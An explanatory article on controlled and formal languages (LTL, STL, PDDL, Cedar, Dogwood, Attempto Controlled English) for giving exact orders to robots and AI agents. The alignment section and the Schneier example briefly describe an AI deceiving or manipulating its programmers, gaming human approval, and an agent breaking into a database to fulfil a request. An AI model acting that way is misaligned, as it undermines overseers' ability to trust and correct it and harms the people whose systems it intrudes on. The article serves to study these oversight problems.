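# Controlled natural languages and formal specification languages for commanding AI systems

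## What it means to command a machine in a restricted or formal language

A controlled natural language is a restricted version of a natural language such as English, with a defined vocabulary and grammar and, in the strict cases, one fixed meaning per sentence. A formal specification language is an artificial language with exact syntax and semantics, made for stating what a system must or must not do. Computer scientists first used formal specification languages mainly to check programs. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, for that purpose in 1977. Roboticists have since used LTL to tell machines what to do, and *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) notes that numerous robotics systems now rely on it.

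Formal languages are attractive because they allow guarantees about a robot's behavior. As Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, a program can use a formula and a model of the robot to compute a controller under which every run of the robot satisfies the formula. But the guarantee covers only the formula, so if the formula differs from what the person meant, the robot will reliably carry out the wrong task.

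### An order with several meanings

Suppose a hospital worker tells a delivery robot, "Take the two samples to the lab, and stay out of the ward unless a nurse says it is fine."

This instruction leaves several questions open, although it sounds clear. The robot has to choose whether to carry both samples in one trip or make two, and if the hospital has a blood laboratory and a pathology laboratory, it has to choose between them. If a nurse says at nine o'clock that it is fine, the instruction doesn't specify whether the permission still holds at noon, for a second visit, or after another nurse has come on shift. It also doesn't specify whether any nurse can give permission or only one who works on that ward. The grammar is ambiguous too, because the "unless" clause most likely applies only to the part about the ward, but a listener could apply it to the whole sentence, in which case a nurse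 could also excuse the robot from the delivery.

A hospital porter would settle most of these points without noticing them. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, give the everyday example that a friend who agrees to get you coffee will pour or buy a cup, not bring back a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. The friend relies on shared background to fill in what the request leaves unspecified, and a machine may lack that background or apply it differently.

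Interpretive discretion is the recipient's freedom to choose among the meanings an order's words allow. The idea comes from law, where judges have this freedom whenever a statute fails to settle a case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applies it to the people and programs that evaluate AI outputs. They exercise discretion when their principles conflict or give too little guidance.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much room for interpretation ordinary English leaves in rules of conduct. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude models and had five language models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response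 must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 percent. These figures count conversations in which only one model disagreed, and the rules are far more abstract than an order to carry samples, so we should not expect models to disagree that often about a delivery.

The same paper has an example closer to robotics. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. They added that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and that a couple was insisting on going to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. When the researchers later told it that time had passed, without changing the wording of the law, it let the couple out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than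 good.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and incompleteness

Orders go wrong in at least three ways, and the remedies differ.

An order is ambiguous when it has several meanings, each of them exact. "The lab" is ambiguous in a hospital with two labs, and "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples on it (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*). A sentence's structure can also be ambiguous. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the order "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If the avoidance applies only to reaching C, the robot may drive through A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole task, the robot must keep out of A whichever goal it picks. Each reading has a precise formula, and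 a planner that uses the wrong one will produce a route that satisfies the formula but isn't what the user meant.

Vagueness is the lack of an exact boundary. A robot with its front wheels over the threshold is neither clearly in the ward nor clearly out of it. Sun and colleagues give the examples "Clean this table thoroughly" and "Move closer to the table". The second is vague about the distance and, in a room with several tables, also ambiguous about which table is meant.

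The difference between ambiguity and vagueness matters because it affects what a speaker can do about each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended. Someone who says "child" can add that they meant an immature human and not an offspring of any age. They cannot in the same way make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen, because the word never had that meaning. Similarly, the hospital worker usually already had a particular lab in mind, but there may be no answer to how far over the threshold counts as "in". The hospital can rule that no part of the robot may pass the door line, and perhaps it should, but it would then be making a new rule. In linguistics, Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* draws a similar distinction, treating ambiguity as uncertainty about how one level of representation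 maps to another, and vagueness as uncertainty about what a particular term means.

An order is incomplete if it fails to cover a case, even if every word in it is exact. The hospital worker's order gives no instructions for a locked lab, a leaking sample tube or a fire alarm, and it sets no deadline. It also doesn't cover the possibility that the only route to the lab runs through the ward while no nurse is around.

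The three often appear under one label. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that must decide whether to act, ask or refuse, calls an order ambiguous if it has several matching objects, an under-specified destination, an open sequence or scope, a missing parameter with no safe default, or an unknown preference. By the distinctions above, a missing parameter is a gap and several matching objects are an ambiguity, though a robot might reasonably respond to both with a question. A real hospital comes with no guarantee that a description of it is complete, so *CATWAY* supplies one to keep incompleteness out of its experiment. It lists 18 named locations and ten numbered safety rules for each setting, then states that the description is complete and that the robot should infer no extra objects or capabilities.

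Schneier and Raghavan doubt that better specification can ever fully capture what people want, because wants are always underspecified and nobody can list every caveat and exception. They describe two ways an AI agent can satisfy a request badly. It may take the words literally and deliver something nobody wanted, such as a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. Or it may deliver exactly what was wanted but cause harm in the process, such as by breaking into an airline's database to book a flight. An exact language is a promising remedy for the first problem, since it can rule out the unwanted meaning. It helps much less with the second, because "book a flight" was already clear and the order failed to say what the agent must not do.

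### Three ways to narrow the choice

A person who wants to leave less to the machine's interpretation can write the order in restricted English. In Attempto Controlled English, for instance, fixed rules give each permitted sentence one meaning. The language's designers chose that meaning in advance for every user, and the writer has to know which one they chose. The order still looks like ordinary English, so people can read it easily but can also easily mistake its meaning.

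A person can also write directly in a formal specification language. They must then make each choice while writing, because the notation offers no way to leave it open. This takes training, and Schön and colleagues describe writing formulas as one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, along with scalability.

The remaining option is to let the speaker use unrestricted English, have a program translate it into a formula, and ask the speaker to confirm the result. This is the easiest option for the speaker, at least until confirmation. The program proposes one or more readings, and the speaker must notice if the intended one is missing. A program can check that a formula is well formed, but as Schön and colleagues note, a well-formed formula may still differ in meaning from the intended one.

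### Enough temporal logic to read an order

LTL starts from atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about the current moment. Four will do for the hospital robot:

- `s1`: the first sample is in the lab
- `s2`: the second sample is in the lab
- `ward`: the robot is in the ward
- `ok`: a nurse is saying that it is fine

A trace lists the propositions that are true at each moment in a sequence. In the trace `{} {ok} {ward}`, none of the four propositions is true at the first moment, a nurse gives permission at the second, and the robot is in the ward at the third. Traces in LTL are infinite, so Greenman and colleagues' surveys use short traces whose last moment repeats forever.

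A formula is true of some traces and false of the rest. It can use the ordinary logical connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). A formula without temporal operators describes only the first moment of a trace, and adding them lets it describe later moments.

| Operator | Example | What it requires | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X `ok` | A nurse gives permission at the second moment | `{} {ok} {}` | `{ok} {} {}` |
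| Eventually | F `s1` | The first sample is in the lab at some moment, now or later | `{} {} {s1}` | `{} {} {}` |
| Always | G ¬`ward` | The robot is out of the ward at every moment | `{} {s1} {s1}` | `{} {ward} {}` |
| Strong until | ¬`ward` U `ok` | Permission comes at some moment, and the robot is out of the ward at every moment before it | `{} {} {ok} {ward}` | `{} {} {}` |
| Weak until | ¬`ward` W `ok` | The same, except that permission need never come; if it never does, the robot stays out forever | `{} {} {}` | `{} {ward} {ok}` |

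Formulas can be combined, as when Schön and colleagues translate "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" as F `street_5` ∧ G ¬`parking_lot_2`. Operators can also be nested, and adding one can change what a formula requires. The formula F `s1` accepts the trace `{} {s1} {}`, in which the sample reaches the lab but is gone at the next step. To require that the sample arrive and stay, one writes F G `s1`, which means that from some moment on, the sample is always in the lab.

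Strong until, *a* U *b*, holds on a trace when *b* is true at some moment *k* and *a* is true at every moment before *k*. Weak until, *a* W *b*, is defined as (*a* U *b*) ∨ G *a*. Suppose no nurse speaks all day and the robot stays out of the ward. The robot has obeyed under weak until but failed under strong until, which also requires that permission come, even though the robot cannot make a nurse speak. Roughly half of the 57 students in one round of Greenman and colleagues' surveys confused the two, as did a couple of the 29 researchers in another, all of whom had met LTL before. Some respondents made a different mistake and took *a* U *b* to mean that *a* must stop once *b* begins, which would turn the hospital robot's permission to enter the ward into a duty to enter it.

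Neither version of "until" restricts the robot after the first permission. In the trace `{} {ok} {ward} {ward}`, the nurse gives permission once and the robot then stays in the ward for good. The formula ¬`ward` W `ok` accepts this trace, but G (`ward` → `ok`) rejects it because it allows the robot in the ward only at moments when a nurse is giving permission. The hospital worker may well have wanted permission to last longer than a moment but not forever.

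LTL does not specify where the ward begins. Engineers define that separately, through what Schön and colleagues call a labeling function, which assigns to every state of the robot the propositions that hold in it. The threshold problem remains in the definition of `ward`.

### Orders that need no guess about the speaker

A machine usually fills the gaps in an order by inferring what the speaker wants. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, would like orders that work without that inference. Their reasons concern systems far more capable than a delivery robot.

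The clearest case is the *Behaviorist genie*, a proposal on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an advanced AI that pursues limited goals set by its user. This one would understand material objects and technology very well but would model minds only within a permitted class of simple models. The name refers to behaviorism, B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental life.

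Detailed models of minds are useful, but Arbital lists several dangers that seem to depend on them. An AI that predicts its programmers well is better able to deceive or manipulate them. A sufficiently rich simulation of a person might be sentient, in which case running or deleting it would wrong someone. The literature calls this possibility mindcrime. The AI might also model distant hostile superintelligences, or find it easier to improve itself.

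A behaviorist genie could not safely rely on inferred intent, because it would lack the model needed to infer it. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how well they understand what people intend. At the lowest level, an AI has no grasp of human intentions. Told to cure cancer, it may propose plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, and people must veto them. At the next level, it has a background sense of which things people consider important, and needs fewer rounds of questions. It gains a psychological model that lets it work out why the user gave the order only at a higher level. A behaviorist genie would have to stay near the bottom, so its users would have to spell out far more. Arbital suggests that the genie might be allowed a somewhat fuller model of its programmers' intentions, one too crude for manipulating them, but lists a safe class of human models among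 the things designers would need to find.

Another argument for explicit orders applies even to machines that guess well what users want. Arbital warns that if a genie almost always guesses correctly, users stop checking, perhaps when its guesses are right 99 percent of the time but the stakes require 99.999999 percent.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI's work is harder to audit if the AI has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and human reviewers like the design. If the AI has no model of people, the reviewers' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may appeal to them partly for that reason, much as a student who drills on past exams may score well without knowing the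 subject. Kumar and Garrabrant name systems with clear formal specifications as one line of work that avoids this problem.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, criticized the proposal in a comment on the Arbital page, saying that people would hardly accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that it would make the problem much easier, because he thought an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably show up elsewhere. Current practice also departs from the proposal. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text and video to make human models much more likely.

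Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that explicit specifications are fragile, since they usually omit something people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a loosely stated task into a correct specification without modelling humans. If a nurse writes the formula herself, the robot does not need to model her to produce it, but she has to learn LTL. If a program writes it for her, that program may need to model her instead.

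## Choosing the formal language in which the order will be executed

Someone has to choose the formal language before the nurse, or a program acting for her, can write the formula. That choice sets the expressible range, which is the set of meanings an order can have. If the language has no notation for deadlines, careful translation and confirmation cannot add a deadline to the order.

The hospital order combines a goal (both samples in the lab), a restriction on the route, and a permission that lifts the restriction. A sensible hospital would probably add a time limit and a maximum temperature for the samples. No commonly used formal language handles all of these equally well.

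### Linear temporal logic for order and avoidance

LTL suits orders about what must come first and what must never happen. One reading of the hospital order is F `s1` ∧ F `s2` ∧ (¬`ward` W `ok`), which means that each sample eventually reaches the lab and the robot stays out of the ward until a nurse gives permission.

The formula sets no time limits. A moment in LTL has no fixed length, so a delivery next year would satisfy "eventually". An engineer can set each moment to one minute and write a ten-minute deadline as a chain of alternatives (the sample is in the lab now, or at the next moment, or at the one after that, and so on), but a longer deadline needs a longer chain, and the engineer has to rewrite the chain if the length of a moment changes.

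Counting is possible but awkward. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) gives a formula for visiting a place at most a set number of times, with one layer of nesting per visit. The formula counts moments spent in the place, so a robot with a limit of three breaks the rule if it waits there for four moments in a row, though most people would call that one visit.

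### Signal temporal logic for deadlines and measurements

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with conditions on measured quantities, such as "the temperature is at most 8 °C", and attaches time intervals to the operators. F[0,4] means "at some time in the next four minutes" and G[0,4] means "throughout the next four minutes". The order "Get the sample within 2 metres of the lab bench in four minutes, and never let it get warmer than 8 °C on the way" becomes

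G[0,4] (`temp` ≤ 8) ∧ F[0,4] (`dist` ≤ 2).

STL also gives each run a robustness score, a number for how comfortably the run satisfies the formula or how badly it fails. For a condition such as `temp` ≤ 8, the score at each time is the limit minus the measurement. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. Suppose the robot records these values once a minute:

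| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 − temperature | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Distance to bench (m) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 − distance | −38 | −23 | −10 | −1 | 2 |

The "always" part scores 0.5, its lowest score at any moment, and the "eventually" part scores 2, its highest. The whole order gets the lower of the two, 0.5, so the robot obeyed it with half a degree to spare. If the deadline had been three minutes, the highest distance score would have been −1, so the whole order would have scored −1 and the robot would have failed.

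A planner can use the score to correct itself. In *T^3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025), a language model proposes a series of waypoints with times, and a checker computes the score. If the score is negative, the model gets the failed plan back and tries again. In one test order, a household robot must visit every room except two within 30 seconds.

In the three-minute case the robot was a minute late, but its score of −1 is in metres, because the score measures how far the robot was from the bench at the deadline. The example also compares half a degree with two metres, which is meaningful only if an engineer chooses a common scale. A checker that receives one reading a minute will miss a sample that warms to 9 °C and cools again between readings.

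### Planning and robot-control languages for goals and steps

A planning language describes what the robot can do and where it should end up, and a program called a planner finds the steps. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The writer gives each action a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take it, and an effect, which holds afterwards:

```
(:action put-down
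  :parameters (?s)
  :precondition (and (carrying ?s) (robot-at lab))
  :effect (and (in-lab ?s) (not (carrying ?s))))

(:goal (and (in-lab s1) (in-lab s2)))
```

The goal lets the planner choose whether the robot makes one trip or two. In basic PDDL, the goal also leaves the route open, so the planner may send the robot through the ward. To prevent that, the writer has to restrict the actions, for instance by making a nurse's permission a precondition of moving into the ward. Later versions of PDDL add durations, numbers and constraints on the whole course of a plan.

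The quality of a plan is limited by how well its actions are described. Li and Zhao note that methods which break an order into subtasks for a classical planner often produce sequences that a robot with complicated dynamics cannot carry out, and that disturbances force such systems to replan.

A program in a robot-control language goes further and lists each step: `go_to(desk); pick_up(s1); pick_up(s2); go_to(lab); put_down(s1); put_down(s2)`. This program specifies one trip rather than two. But if the lab is locked, the robot has no instruction to follow unless the writer added a branch for that case. Menghi and colleagues add that roboticists' specialised mission languages usually work only with particular types of robot and support a limited range of missions.

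### Policy languages for an agent's tool calls

Many AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to look up an account or issue a refund. Rules written in a policy language determine which calls may go through. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed a policy language called Cedar and uses it in AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rules. The language model has no part in that check, so neither its mistakes nor instructions planted by an attacker can switch the check off.

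AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* includes a rule that lets one agent process refunds below $500. With its long identifiers shortened, the rule is:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, whatever order the rules are in. With this rule alone, Cedar would deny everything the agent might try, including a refund of exactly $500.

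Under default denial, the agent cannot act in any case the rule writer forgot to permit. That may be inconvenient for a customer who is owed $500, but it is usually safer than letting the agent guess. However, *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. A faulty `permit` therefore grants nothing, but if a `forbid` is faulty, a broader `permit` may let through a request that should have been blocked. AgentCore reduces this risk by checking rules against the tools' descriptions before using the rules.

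Cedar has no loops and stores no history, which makes its rules easy for a program to analyse. In an AWS example, a `permit` rule allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a `forbid` rule blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule cancels the first completely, and the analysis can detect this before any customer requests a refund. The analysis can also compare an old and a new set of rules by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. If it proves that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent.

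The tradeoff is that Cedar evaluates each request separately. It therefore gives the same answer to a transfer to account 42 whether the agent looked up the account number a minute ago or invented it.

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to add conditions on what an agent did earlier. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and the rules on permitting and forbidding stay the same. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a rule that allows a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. Again with shortened names:

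```
permit(principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"get_balance"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount }
};
```

The last line requires the transfer's destination to match the account number returned by the earlier lookup. If the agent looks up one account and tries to pay another, Dogwood denies the transfer. Cedar alone cannot express this rule. A programmer could keep the history elsewhere and pass Cedar a yes-or-no answer with each request, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that Dogwood's interpreter does roughly this internally. But without Dogwood, the rule would be in the programmer's code, where an auditor reading the policy would not see it. The rule would also be clumsy in LTL, which has no variable for "the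 same account" and would need separate propositions for every account.

Time windows also force the writer to settle questions that English leaves open. If the hospital's permission worked like this lookup, a nurse's "fine" at nine o'clock would have lapsed by noon. Another of AWS's examples makes each approval good for a single transfer. Under that rule, a second visit to the ward would need new permission.

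A writer can still give an order a precise but wrong meaning. InfoQ describes a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The two versions differ by one word, `response` or `request`, and the English order "Don't transfer more than $5,000" doesn't show that the writer has to choose between them.

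Dogwood lacks some of Cedar's advantages. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which is why AWS made a separate language, and that evaluation can take longer as the record of events grows. The open-source interpreter is for testing, not production, although AgentCore supports the language. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a later AWS service, in preview, in which a language model drafts policies and automated reasoning flags conflicts among them. It is unclear whether those checks extend to temporal conditions.

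According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore also limits each condition to the previous 24 hours, each policy to three temporal operators, and the history to a single session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can escape a limit of three transfers by starting a new session. AWS warns developers not to rely on such limits against a determined caller.

Neither Cedar nor Dogwood can require an agent to act, so an agent that never sends the refund breaks no rule in either language. Rules about what must eventually happen are a planned feature of Dogwood, but for now the order itself has to reach the agent in some other form.

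### Ready-made patterns

People who choose LTL can use templates instead of writing every formula from scratch. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of reusable templates for common requirements, called specification patterns. The patterns include absence (something never happens), response (whenever one thing happens, another follows) and precedence (one thing happens only after another). Each can apply to a whole run or to part of it, such as everything after a certain event. The hospital's ward rule is an example of precedence, because permission must come before entry. The three researchers collected more than 500 specifications and found that most fitted their patterns.

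Menghi and colleagues made a similar catalogue for mobile robots, starting from 245 requirements in robotics papers. Its 22 patterns cover visiting and patrolling places, avoiding them, and reacting to events. Each comes with a formula and examples of traces that satisfy or violate it.

The catalogue is useful partly because it separates meanings that English runs together. Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen and the office "in order". An expert might write F (`kitchen` ∧ F `office`), but this also accepts a robot that goes to the office first, then to the kitchen and then back to the office. The catalogue offers three patterns, which differ as follows:

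| Rooms visited | Sequenced visit | Ordered visit | Strict ordered visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, office | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| kitchen, hall, kitchen, office | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| office, kitchen, office | accepts | rejects | rejects |

To test the catalogue's coverage, two of the researchers who wrote it independently tried to use its patterns to express 436 English requirements from existing robot-development tools. They could express 370 of them, or 85 percent. At least one of the two considered 102 of the 370 ambiguous. For the other 268, they chose the same patterns only 112 times. Some of the differing choices may be nearly equivalent, but the result suggests that even people who wrote the catalogue often formalise a requirement differently when they both consider it clear.

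The researchers also report that the patterns cover 92 percent of 1,216 LTL specifications from one of those tools. That figure is generous, since only 424 (35 percent) matched at first. To reach 92 percent, they added patterns suggested by the same specifications, rewrote formulas that referred to the past, and counted 127 simple statements about the starting state. Most of the initial shortfall came from one missing pattern, for a reaction due at the very next moment, so a modest addition to the catalogue raised coverage considerably. A team with a different kind of robot will probably find that other patterns are missing.

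### Matching the language to the order

The choice depends first on what the order is about, and then on whether the system can observe what the language refers to.

| The order concerns | Suitable language | What the system has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence or avoidance | LTL | Whether each proposition is true at each moment |
| Deadlines or measured quantities | STL | Measurements with times, taken often enough |
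| A result, with the steps left open | PDDL | The starting state and whether each action worked |
| A fixed series of steps | A robot-control language | Whether each step has finished |
| Permission to make a tool call | Cedar | The call and who is making it |
| Permission that depends on earlier calls | Dogwood | A trustworthy record of those calls |

People may find the last column harder to satisfy than the middle one. The formula ¬`ward` W `ok` is exact, but the robot has to recognise that the person speaking is a nurse and that what she said was permission. If it mistakes something else for a nurse's permission, it will enter the ward while still following the formula. The hospital might do better to redefine `ok` as a nurse pressing a button at the ward door. This order is narrower than the original, since a nurse down the corridor can no longer call out her permission, but the robot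 can reliably tell when she has given permission.

With software agents, it also matters where the information comes from. In one of AWS's examples, a customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, while the order size comes from the model's tool call. Checking the size still works, because the tool will act on the same number that the gateway checked. But if a rule permits refunds when "the customer has returned the item", and the only evidence of the return is the model's output, the rule cannot ensure that the item was returned.

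An order that combines several concerns may need more than one language. The hospital could specify the delivery in STL and access to the ward's electronic door in Cedar. It would then need to check the two specifications together, because the planner may choose a route through a door that the Cedar policy does not permit the robot to open.

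## Writing orders in Attempto Controlled English

A hospital worker who doesn't want to learn STL or Cedar might prefer an exact language that looks like English. Researchers at the University of Zurich designed Attempto Controlled English (ACE) to be such a language. For example, a program can translate the ACE sentence "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged" into logic without guessing what the writer meant.

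Kuhn (2015) recounts in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* that ACE first appeared in 1996 as a language for software specifications, and that its developers later turned to knowledge representation. Both uses mostly involve describing things, so ACE is mostly made up of statements. It now also has commands, but they are a small and rather undeveloped part of the language.

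### Rules that leave one reading

A program that accepts unrestricted English can list every reading of a sentence for the user to choose from, or it can use knowledge of the situation to rule out implausible readings. Schwertel objects in *Controlling Plural Ambiguities in Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* that choosing from a long list burdens the user and that the relevant knowledge is extremely hard to formalise. Even "Four men lift three tables" has seven readings by one linguist's count, depending on who lifts together and how many tables there are in total.

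ACE avoids the list with two sets of rules. Construction rules exclude some sentences from the language. For example, "John sees his wife" is not ACE, because "his" cannot refer to the subject of its own verb, so the writer has to put "his own wife". Interpretation rules assign one reading to each sentence that remains. These rules depend only on the wording, so a construction gets the same reading in every context, however odd the result.

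Most of the examples below come from the Attempto Project's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*.

| ACE sentence | Its meaning in ACE | How to express another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters two cards. | The clerk enters the two cards as a group, in one act | A clerk enters each of two cards. |
| A customer enters a card with a code. | "With a code" describes the entering, not the card | A customer enters a card that carries a code. |
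| A client enters a red card or enters a blue card and enters a code. | The code goes only with the blue card | A client enters a red card or enters a blue card, and enters a code. |
| A cat is an animal. | There is at least one cat that is an animal | Every cat is an animal. |
| John goes to the bank. | If the text has not mentioned a bank, John goes to some bank or other | There is a bank. John goes to the bank. |
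| A man sees a dog of Mary and John. | The dog belongs to both Mary and John | A man sees John and a dog of Mary. |

The rule for "and" and "or" would settle the kind of structural ambiguity that Fushimi and colleagues found in "reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Under this rule, a robot that "visits the lab or visits the clinic and avoids the ward" has to avoid the ward only if it visits the clinic. A comma before "and" makes it avoid the ward in both cases. A hurried writer could easily leave out that comma, which would allow the robot to drive through the ward on its way to the lab.

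Writers can add their own nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, but not function words such as "every", "if" and "not", which are built into the language and determine the logical structure of its sentences.

### From a sentence to a formula

In English, "Every nurse checks a sample" may mean that each nurse checks some sample, perhaps a different one each time, or that all the nurses check the same sample. The Attempto Project's *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report* resolves this ambiguity by word order. The scope of "every" or "a" starts at that word and runs to the end of the sentence. "Every nurse" comes first, so the sample may vary from nurse to nurse.

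The parser, the program that analyses the sentence, first produces a discourse representation structure (DRS). This is a list of the things a text is about, together with a list of conditions on them. One DRS can contain others, joined by connectives such as "if … then" and "not". A DRS covers the whole text, which lets later sentences refer back to things that earlier ones introduced. In a slightly simplified version of the notation used by Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, the sentence becomes:

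```
[A]      object(A, nurse, countable, na, eq, 1)
  =>
[B, C]   object(B, sample, countable, na, eq, 1)
         predicate(C, check, A, B)
```

The part above the arrow is the "if" and the part below it is the "then". A is one nurse and B is one sample. The entry `na` fills a slot for a unit of measurement, which doesn't apply to a nurse. C is the act of checking, which has its own letter so that an adverb such as "carefully" can attach to it.

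The parser's output can then go into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individual things, their properties and their relations. Its two quantifiers are ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Letters in a DRS mean "there is", except those in an "if" part, which mean "for every". Leaving out the act C and the numbers, we get

∀A (`nurse`(A) → ∃B (`sample`(B) ∧ `check`(A, B))).

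In words, for every A, if A is a nurse, then there is a sample B that A checks. A writer who means one shared sample has to write "There is a sample that every nurse checks", which moves the sample to the front:

∃B (`sample`(B) ∧ ∀A (`nurse`(A) → `check`(A, B))).

The system shows how it analysed a sentence by returning a paraphrase in ACE, so the writer never has to see these formulas. In Schwertel's example, a user types "John enters a card with a code" and gets back "John {enters a card with a code}." The braces show that the system took "with a code" to modify "enters". Schwertel remarks that the user probably meant something else. To say that the card has the code, the user types "John enters a card that has a code", and the system returns "John enters {a card that has a code}."

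The user can accept the paraphrase or reword the sentence, but is not offered alternatives. A paraphrase that differs from the original by only one pair of braces is also easy to approve without thinking. Someone who wrote "A cat is an animal" would be more likely to notice the problem if the paraphrase were "There is a cat that is an animal".

### The hospital order in ACE

The order "Take the two samples to the lab, and stay out of the ward unless a nurse says it is fine" breaks several rules of Attempto Controlled English (ACE). In the Attempto Project's grammar, a command consists of the addressee, a comma, a single verb phrase and an exclamation mark, as in "John, go to the house!" The worker therefore has to name the robot (say, Rover) and state the delivery and the ward rule separately. A noun can follow "the" or a number but not both, which rules out "the two samples". "Unless" is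 not one of ACE's function words. A pronoun also has to refer to something in the text, so "it" might be interpreted as the ward, and the exception would then apply when a nurse says the ward is fine.

The delivery survives with small changes:

```
There is a pathology-lab. There are 2 samples.
Rover, take the samples to the pathology-lab!
```

The statements in the first line establish which samples and which lab the command refers to. Without them, "the samples" and "the pathology-lab" would refer to nothing earlier in the text, so the command would mean that Rover should take some samples to some pathology lab, and any two samples in the building would satisfy it. The worker also cannot introduce the samples in the command and mention them again afterwards, because later sentences cannot refer back to a noun that first appears in a command.

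The plural rule partly determines whether Rover makes one trip or two. "The samples" refers to a group, so there is one act of taking. "Each of the samples" would require two acts, but the logic allows them to happen at the same time, so Rover could still carry both samples in one trip.

The ward rule is much harder to write. The printed grammar does not allow "Rover, do not enter the ward!" as a command, because "not" occurs only with the verb forms of statements and questions. "Rover must not enter the ward" also fails, because the only negation ACE allows for "must" is "does not have to", which has a different meaning. The worker has to state that Rover stays out, by writing "Rover does not enter the ward" or, more emphatically, "It is necessary that Rover does not enter the ward."

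To add the nurse, the worker can use "if". After "There is a ward", the grammar allows at least three versions, and they do different things:

| ACE sentence | When Rover stays out |
|---|---|
| If a nurse does not consent then Rover does not enter the ward. | When even one nurse does not consent |
| If no nurse consents then Rover does not enter the ward. | When it is a fact that no nurse consents |
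| If it is not provable that a nurse consents then Rover does not enter the ward. | When the system cannot prove that any nurse consents |

The formula for "If a nurse does not consent" covers every nurse who does not consent, because the nurse is in the "if" part. Rover would therefore need every nurse's consent. Many people would write this phrase to mean "if no nurse consents".

"If no nurse consents" has the right structure but is of little use to a robot with incomplete records. A lack of recorded consent doesn't prove that nobody consented, so the rule never takes effect. "It is not provable that" uses negation as failure, an addition to standard first-order logic that treats a failed search for a proof as grounds for a conclusion. The hospital probably wants this version, which resembles Cedar's default denial.

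### Time and permission

Even the best of the three versions is a statement about Rover. If Rover enters the ward without consent, the statement is false, but nothing in ACE requires Rover to keep it true. The hospital's engineers would have to program Rover to treat statements about its own behavior as rules.

Imperative sentences are not much better defined. Fuchs and colleagues translate "John, get a beer!" into a DRS labelled COMMAND that describes a beer and John getting it. They give no rule for when a command counts as obeyed. The Haskell package *ace*, an ACE parser on Hackage, omits commands.

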